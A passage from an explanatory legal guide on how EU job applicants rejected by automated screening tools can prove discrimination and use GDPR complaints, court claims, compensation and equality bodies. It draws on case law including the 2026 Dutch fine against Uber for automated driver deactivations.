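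An applicant can make a stronger case by proving separately that people with long CV gaps pass less often and that disabled people are much more likely to have such gaps. The difference between a 10% pass rate for people with gaps and 30% for the others would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 rounds. Together, the two facts show that disabled applicants are at a disadvantage. The employer could answer that people with gaps passed less often because they were less qualified in other ways. Scoring the same CVs again with the gaps closed would test this.

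In practice, the employer would seldom know that 80 of its applicants were disabled. If only half of them had disclosed their disability, and they passed at the same rate as those who had not, the employer's records would show 8 of 40 disabled applicants passing and count the other 40 as non-disabled. The recorded difference in pass rates between disabled and non-disabled applicants would then be one that arises by chance about one time in four, so an honest audit could easily find no evidence of discrimination.

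The applicant's own file contains none of these figures. It can show that she has a gap, lost eight points and failed by two. That proves how the rule affected her, but not that disabled applicants pass less often than others, because her file could look the same if they passed equally often.

### Getting information about other applicants

One way around this is to use public statistics. ERA, the Academy of European Law, describes the case of Minoo Schuch-Ghannadan, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna who alleged sex discrimination. She had no figures for the university's staff, so she used Austrian labour-market data showing that more women than men worked part-time. In 2019, the Court held that a claimant does not need specific statistics if they are impossible or difficult to get.

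The applicant with a career gap could combine the employer's explanation of how it deducted points for the gap with public data on disabled people's careers. This may be her most practical option, since she doesn't need access to anyone else's file. Figures on how often disabled people have interrupted their careers would help more than figures on how many are out of work now, but they may be harder to find. The method also works only if she knows the rule behind the deduction. If a language model produced the score and nobody can identify a penalty for gaps, public statistics about gaps prove little.

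Rejected applicants can also pool their access requests. If 50 of them each obtain their data and share it with a union or disability organisation, the replies could show that everyone in the group with an employment gap lost eight points, or that the tool marked down everyone who asked for extra time. The replies would be less useful for measuring the effect of such a rule. They could not show the pass rate, because all 50 applicants were rejected, and people who suspect discrimination are more likely to take part.

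Data donation, in which people voluntarily give copies of their data to researchers or an organisation, can reduce this problem. Successful applicants can contribute too. If a university collected files from 500 people who had applied to employers using the same tool, it could compare scores for similar CVs with and without gaps. Donors could state whether they are disabled without telling any employer. The organisation collecting the data would become a controller of sensitive data, so it would need good security and either explicit consent or another exception for health data. It would also have to make sure that the donors had applied for comparable jobs and that the vendor had not changed the model between their applications.

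Neither method replaces the employer's complete records, which an applicant may be able to get only through a court. EU equality law leaves court-ordered disclosure largely to national procedure. Under the Irish rules in *Kelly*, a court can order disclosure of documents that are relevant and necessary for deciding the case fairly, after weighing any confidentiality, but other member states allow much less disclosure.

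An applicant has a better chance if she asks for less than Kelly did. A table with one row per applicant, showing only the length of any gap, the score and whether the person passed, would be enough to calculate the first two pass rates in the example. She does not need names, CVs or scoring sheets. In a 2023 Swedish case about a construction company's staff register, the Court of Justice held that a court must consider the interests of the people whose data a document contains before ordering a party to produce it. Leaving out the names would do much to protect those people. The court hearing her claim could also ask an expert to rescore a sample of CVs with the gaps closed, if the employer or vendor still had the version of the tool used in March.

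The table would probably not show who was disabled, because most employers do not know. The applicant would have to combine it with public statistics, or ask the court to have an independent expert survey the other applicants confidentially.

The AI Liability Directive would have provided a more uniform solution by giving claimants a right to request disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, but the Commission has withdrawn its proposal. Grozdanovski doubts that the remaining rights to an explanation will help people discover discrimination they do not already have reason to suspect.

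## Complaints to authorities, court claims and compensation

On 15 May, the employer tells the applicant who scored 58 that it stands by her rejection and refuses to compensate her for discrimination. She claimed that compensation in writing on 30 April, so under German law she has until 30 July to sue for it. She can also complain to a supervisory authority, take the employer to court under the GDPR, or ask an equality body for help.

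| Route | Cost to her | Speed | What she needs to show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the supervisory authority (Article 77 GDPR) | Free | News within three months, but a decision can take years | Enough facts for the authority to investigate | An order to the employer or a fine, but no money for her |
| Court order against the employer (Article 79) | Court and lawyers' fees, often including the employer's if she loses | Usually months or longer | A breach of her rights | Her data, a correction or an explanation |
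| Compensation (Article 82) | As for a court order | As for a court order | A breach, damage and a causal link | Money, often a modest sum |
| Equality body | Free | Varies by country | Some reason to suspect discrimination | Advice, a settlement or an opinion, sometimes support in court |
| Employment tribunal or labour court | Low or no fees in some countries, plus any lawyer | A short deadline for starting, then usually months or longer | Facts from which the court may presume discrimination | Compensation, seldom the job |

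### Complaining to a supervisory authority

Article 77 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows a job applicant to complain to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the alleged breach happened. She does not need a lawyer. A short letter with the dates, the employer's replies and the point she disputes should be enough to start.

The main advantage of a complaint is that the authority can investigate. It can demand the tool's settings and the records of all 400 applicants, which she could not get through an access request. It can then order the employer to answer her properly or to stop using the tool. However, it does not have to show her everything it finds, and it cannot award her compensation.

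The Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a corrective measure, for instance if the company has already put things right. An applicant can take the authority to court under Article 78 if it rejects her complaint, does not handle it, or tells her nothing about it for three months.

The authority must update the applicant on the complaint within three months, but a decision can take much longer. In the SCHUFA case, OQ waited 20 months for the Hesse authority to reject her complaint. If the employer has its main establishment in another member state, the authority there usually leads the investigation, and the process tends to take longer. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will limit most of these cross-border investigations to 15 months, with a possible 12-month extension.

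### Going to court as well

Article 79 of the GDPR lets a job applicant sue the employer in the country where it has an establishment or in the country where she lives. If the employer is a public authority exercising its public powers, she can sue only in that authority's country. A court can order the employer to hand over a missing score or to explain the result.

An applicant may also want to stop the tool from being used on her next application, but the GDPR may not be enough for that. In the leading case, *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent details of a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person through Xing, a career network. The applicant asked for a court order to prevent this from happening again. According to MLex's *GDPR provides no judicial remedy to stop further unlawful data processing* (2025), the Court of Justice found that the GDPR does not by itself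 entitle people to such an order if they have not requested erasure. National law can still provide one.

An applicant can complain to the data protection authority and go to court at the same time. In a Hungarian case, a shareholder, BE, had complained to the authority and sued the company over the same request for a recording of a general meeting. *The administrative and civil remedies* (2023), the Court of Justice's press release on the case, confirms that people can pursue both at once. Neither remedy has priority, according to the ICLR case report, so a court does not have to wait for the authority. The Court of Justice left it to member states to prevent the authority and the courts from reaching contradictory decisions.

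She can bring a discrimination claim alongside both, because it concerns a different breach, but she cannot recover the same loss twice. She should not let one route delay another, because a complaint to the data protection authority does not extend the German deadline of 30 July.

### What Article 82 requires

To get compensation under Article 82, an applicant must prove that the employer breached the GDPR, that she suffered damage, and that the breach caused it. The damage can be financial or non-material, such as distress.

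PayTechLaw's *ECJ Judgment* describes the uncertainty before 2023 about whether a breach was enough on its own for compensation, and whether the damage had to be worse than annoyance. The Court of Justice answered both questions in *Österreichische Post*. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer that a man favoured a particular political party, which upset him. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that damage does not have to reach any threshold of seriousness.

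In *Quirin Privatbank*, the Court accepted that a job applicant's worry and annoyance can be non-material damage if he shows that he really had these feelings and that the breach caused them. heise online's *Job application data breach* reports that the applicant feared the recipient of his information, who worked in the same industry, would pass it on to former or potential employers. He also felt humiliated that someone knew his salary negotiations had failed.

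In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court explained that a serious breach does not increase the award, because compensation under Article 82 makes up for the damage and does not punish the company. It also held that a company cannot escape liability just by showing that an employee ignored its instructions. If the employer and the vendor are both responsible, each is liable for the whole amount, so the applicant can claim everything from the employer, which can then recover the vendor's share.

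### Compensation for a late access reply

If the employer had ignored the access request of 3 March until August, the dates alone would prove the breach. In *Brillen Rottler*, the court confirmed that a breach of the right of access can lead to compensation. According to *Access, Abuse, Damages*, a law-firm commentary on that judgment from eh.at, uncertainty about whether a company is processing one's data can count as damage, but the person must prove it.

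German labour courts have been strict about such proof. In February 2025, the Federal Labour Court rejected a former employee's claim over a late and incomplete reply, for which a lower court had awarded him €10,000. The Federal Labour Court held that his worry about misuse of his data was not enough, because any late reply can cause such worry and every breach would then automatically lead to damage. *Brillen Rottler*, decided a year later, makes it harder to dismiss uncertainty altogether. Still, an applicant would need to describe how the delay affected her, preferably with messages or reminders from the time, since saying that she was annoyed would probably not be enough.

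She might also have suffered a financial loss, such as the cost of a lawyer's letter. If the delay made her miss the deadline for a discrimination claim, she could argue that she lost the value of that claim. The employer would reply that she could have brought the claim based on suspicion.

In the example, the employer replied on time but vaguely, and sent the full explanation 11 days later. The applicant would struggle to show that the delay harmed her.

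### Compensation for a lost chance of a job

A claim for lost earnings is worth more than one for distress, but causation is much harder to prove. If the employer's breach was to let software decide alone, she has to show that a person would have decided differently. The employer can argue that a recruiter would also have held the gap in her employment history against her. Even if the software had not deducted points for it, she would only have reached the next stage.

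In June 2025, the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a rejected applicant whom a public university had looked up online. The university had used what it found without telling him. Härting's *Google applicant search 2.0* reports that a lower court had awarded him €1,000 under Article 82, and that he wanted at least €4,000 and a declaration that the university was liable for all further loss. The court did not raise the award, and it refused the declaration because he could not prove that he should have got the post.

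Some legal systems, such as France's, compensate a lost chance in proportion to its size. Suppose an applicant unlawfully rejected at the first stage was out of work for six more months and so lost €20,000 in pay from a job with a salary of €40,000 a year. If applicants at the next stage had, on average, a one in 200 chance of getting the job, her lost chance was worth €100. Had she been unlawfully rejected from a final group of four, with an average chance of one in four, it would have been worth €5,000. A claim for lost earnings under Article 82 is therefore rarely worth the cost of suing over a first-stage rejection.

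A discrimination claim suits her case better, because her complaint is about the deduction for the gap itself. German law allows compensation of up to three months' salary, here €10,000, even for an applicant who would not have got the job anyway. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a sex discrimination case, the Court of Justice accepted such a cap only for those applicants, and required the employer to prove that the person would not have been hired. Equality law also gives her an easier burden of proof, which does not apply to her GDPR claim. German law does not oblige the employer to hire her if she wins.

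She can bring both claims before the same German labour court. At first instance, each side pays its own lawyer whatever the result. In Ireland, she would go to the Workplace Relations Commission, which charges no fee but can award a job applicant at most €13,000 for discrimination.

### Help from an equality body

Equality bodies are public organisations that help people who have faced discrimination. EU law long required member states to have them for race and sex discrimination, but not for disability discrimination. Directive 2024/1499 now requires them for disability discrimination in employment too, and Directive 2024/1500 sets matching standards for bodies that work on equality between women and men at work. The bodies must be independent, help victims free of charge, and have the resources to assess automated systems.

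Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put both directives into national law. If a country is late, its equality body may still have only its older powers. Under the new rules, all equality bodies must be able to submit observations to a court, but each government can choose whether its body sues on a victim's behalf, supports the victim's own case or sues in its own name. It can also choose whether the body's decisions are binding. The applicant should ask early on what the body can do for her, and keep to the court deadline in the meantime.

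An equality body that can sue in its own name could challenge a gap penalty without any applicant having to reveal an illness. In *Feryn* (2008), Belgium's equality body similarly sued a firm although no rejected applicant had come forward. The firm's director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants to fit its doors, and the Court of Justice found that such a statement was direct discrimination even without an identifiable victim.

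### Acting through a non-profit organisation

Under Article 80(1) GDPR, an applicant can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf. The organisation can claim compensation for her only if national law allows it. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as effectively an opt-in system, because each person has to give a mandate. Under Article 80(2), member states can also allow organisations to complain or sue without a mandate, but not to claim compensation without one.

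The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in protecting people's data rights. A disability organisation may not be active in data rights, so it might have to work with a digital rights group. It may not need such a partner in a discrimination claim, because the Employment Equality Directive lets organisations with a legitimate interest support a claimant.

Some countries also allow large collective claims. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that a claim in Amsterdam over Uber's pay system covers drivers in seven countries. Applicants rejected by the same tool could try a similar claim in the Netherlands, but their losses would be harder to calculate together because they would have applied for different jobs with different chances of success.

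### The 2026 fine against Uber

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the complaint, which the association added to in 2021, covered the information drivers received, transfers of their data outside the EU and the automatic deactivation of their accounts. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, and the CNIL helped examine the evidence and the draft decision.

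The complaint led to three fines. In December 2023, the Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million over the information it gave drivers. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports that Uber had also made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their data. In July 2024, the authority fined Uber €290 million for the data transfers. The largest fine, €824,990,000, came with the decision on deactivated accounts, dated 17 August 2026.

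That decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. If Uber's software flagged a driver for possible fraud, it suspended the account temporarily. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives the example of drivers who seemed to take detours to inflate the fare. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted. The authority found that no person took any part in these decisions and that they significantly affected drivers, who lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. It concluded that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22, and had also breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has since stopped both violations.

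Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. The fine also reflects Uber's size. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%.

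Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final decision by 8 October. A court may well reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies.

The drivers get none of the fine. Six years after the original complaint, PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a collective claim for compensation.

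### What the Uber decision means for hiring

The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant. A rejected applicant can argue that permanently losing a job opportunity is at least as serious, even though she had no existing income from the employer to lose. The finding on Article 13 is easier to apply to hiring, since employers have the same duty to tell applicants about solely automated decisions.

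The Dutch authority's decision is less useful against an employer whose recruiter confirms each rejection after five seconds, because the authority found no human involvement and so did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling on Uber's reviewers is a better precedent for such cases.

Rejected applicants would also find it harder to organise such a complaint. The drivers worked for one company and could compare what had happened to them, whereas people who apply for the same job seldom know each other. Few complaints end in a fine. Between 2018 and 2023, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases, according to EDPB statistics that PPC Land cites. An applicant can more realistically hope for an order requiring the employer to answer her.

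### Coordinated enforcement on recruitment in 2027

Each year, the EDPB chooses a topic that national supervisory authorities investigate in parallel, such as access requests in 2024. CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD* reports that the EDPB met on 10 November 2026 to choose the topic for 2027. The EDPB announced that the action will cover automated decision-making in recruitment, with or without AI. The authorities will focus on how employers that use screening tools respect Article 22 and the related right of access.

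Authorities join the 2027 action on recruitment voluntarily, and the EDPB has not yet named those taking part. It has said only that the action will start "in the course of 2027", and has not announced which employers or vendors the authorities will examine, or whether they will open formal investigations or only send questionnaires. The report on the 2024 action appeared in January 2025, so results on recruitment could come in early 2028. That is too late for anyone with a claim to file now, but a complaint that reaches an authority before the action starts could draw its attention to a particular tool. If the Digital Omnibus changes the contract exception in the meantime, the authorities may have to judge older and newer rejections by the same tool under different versions of Article 22.
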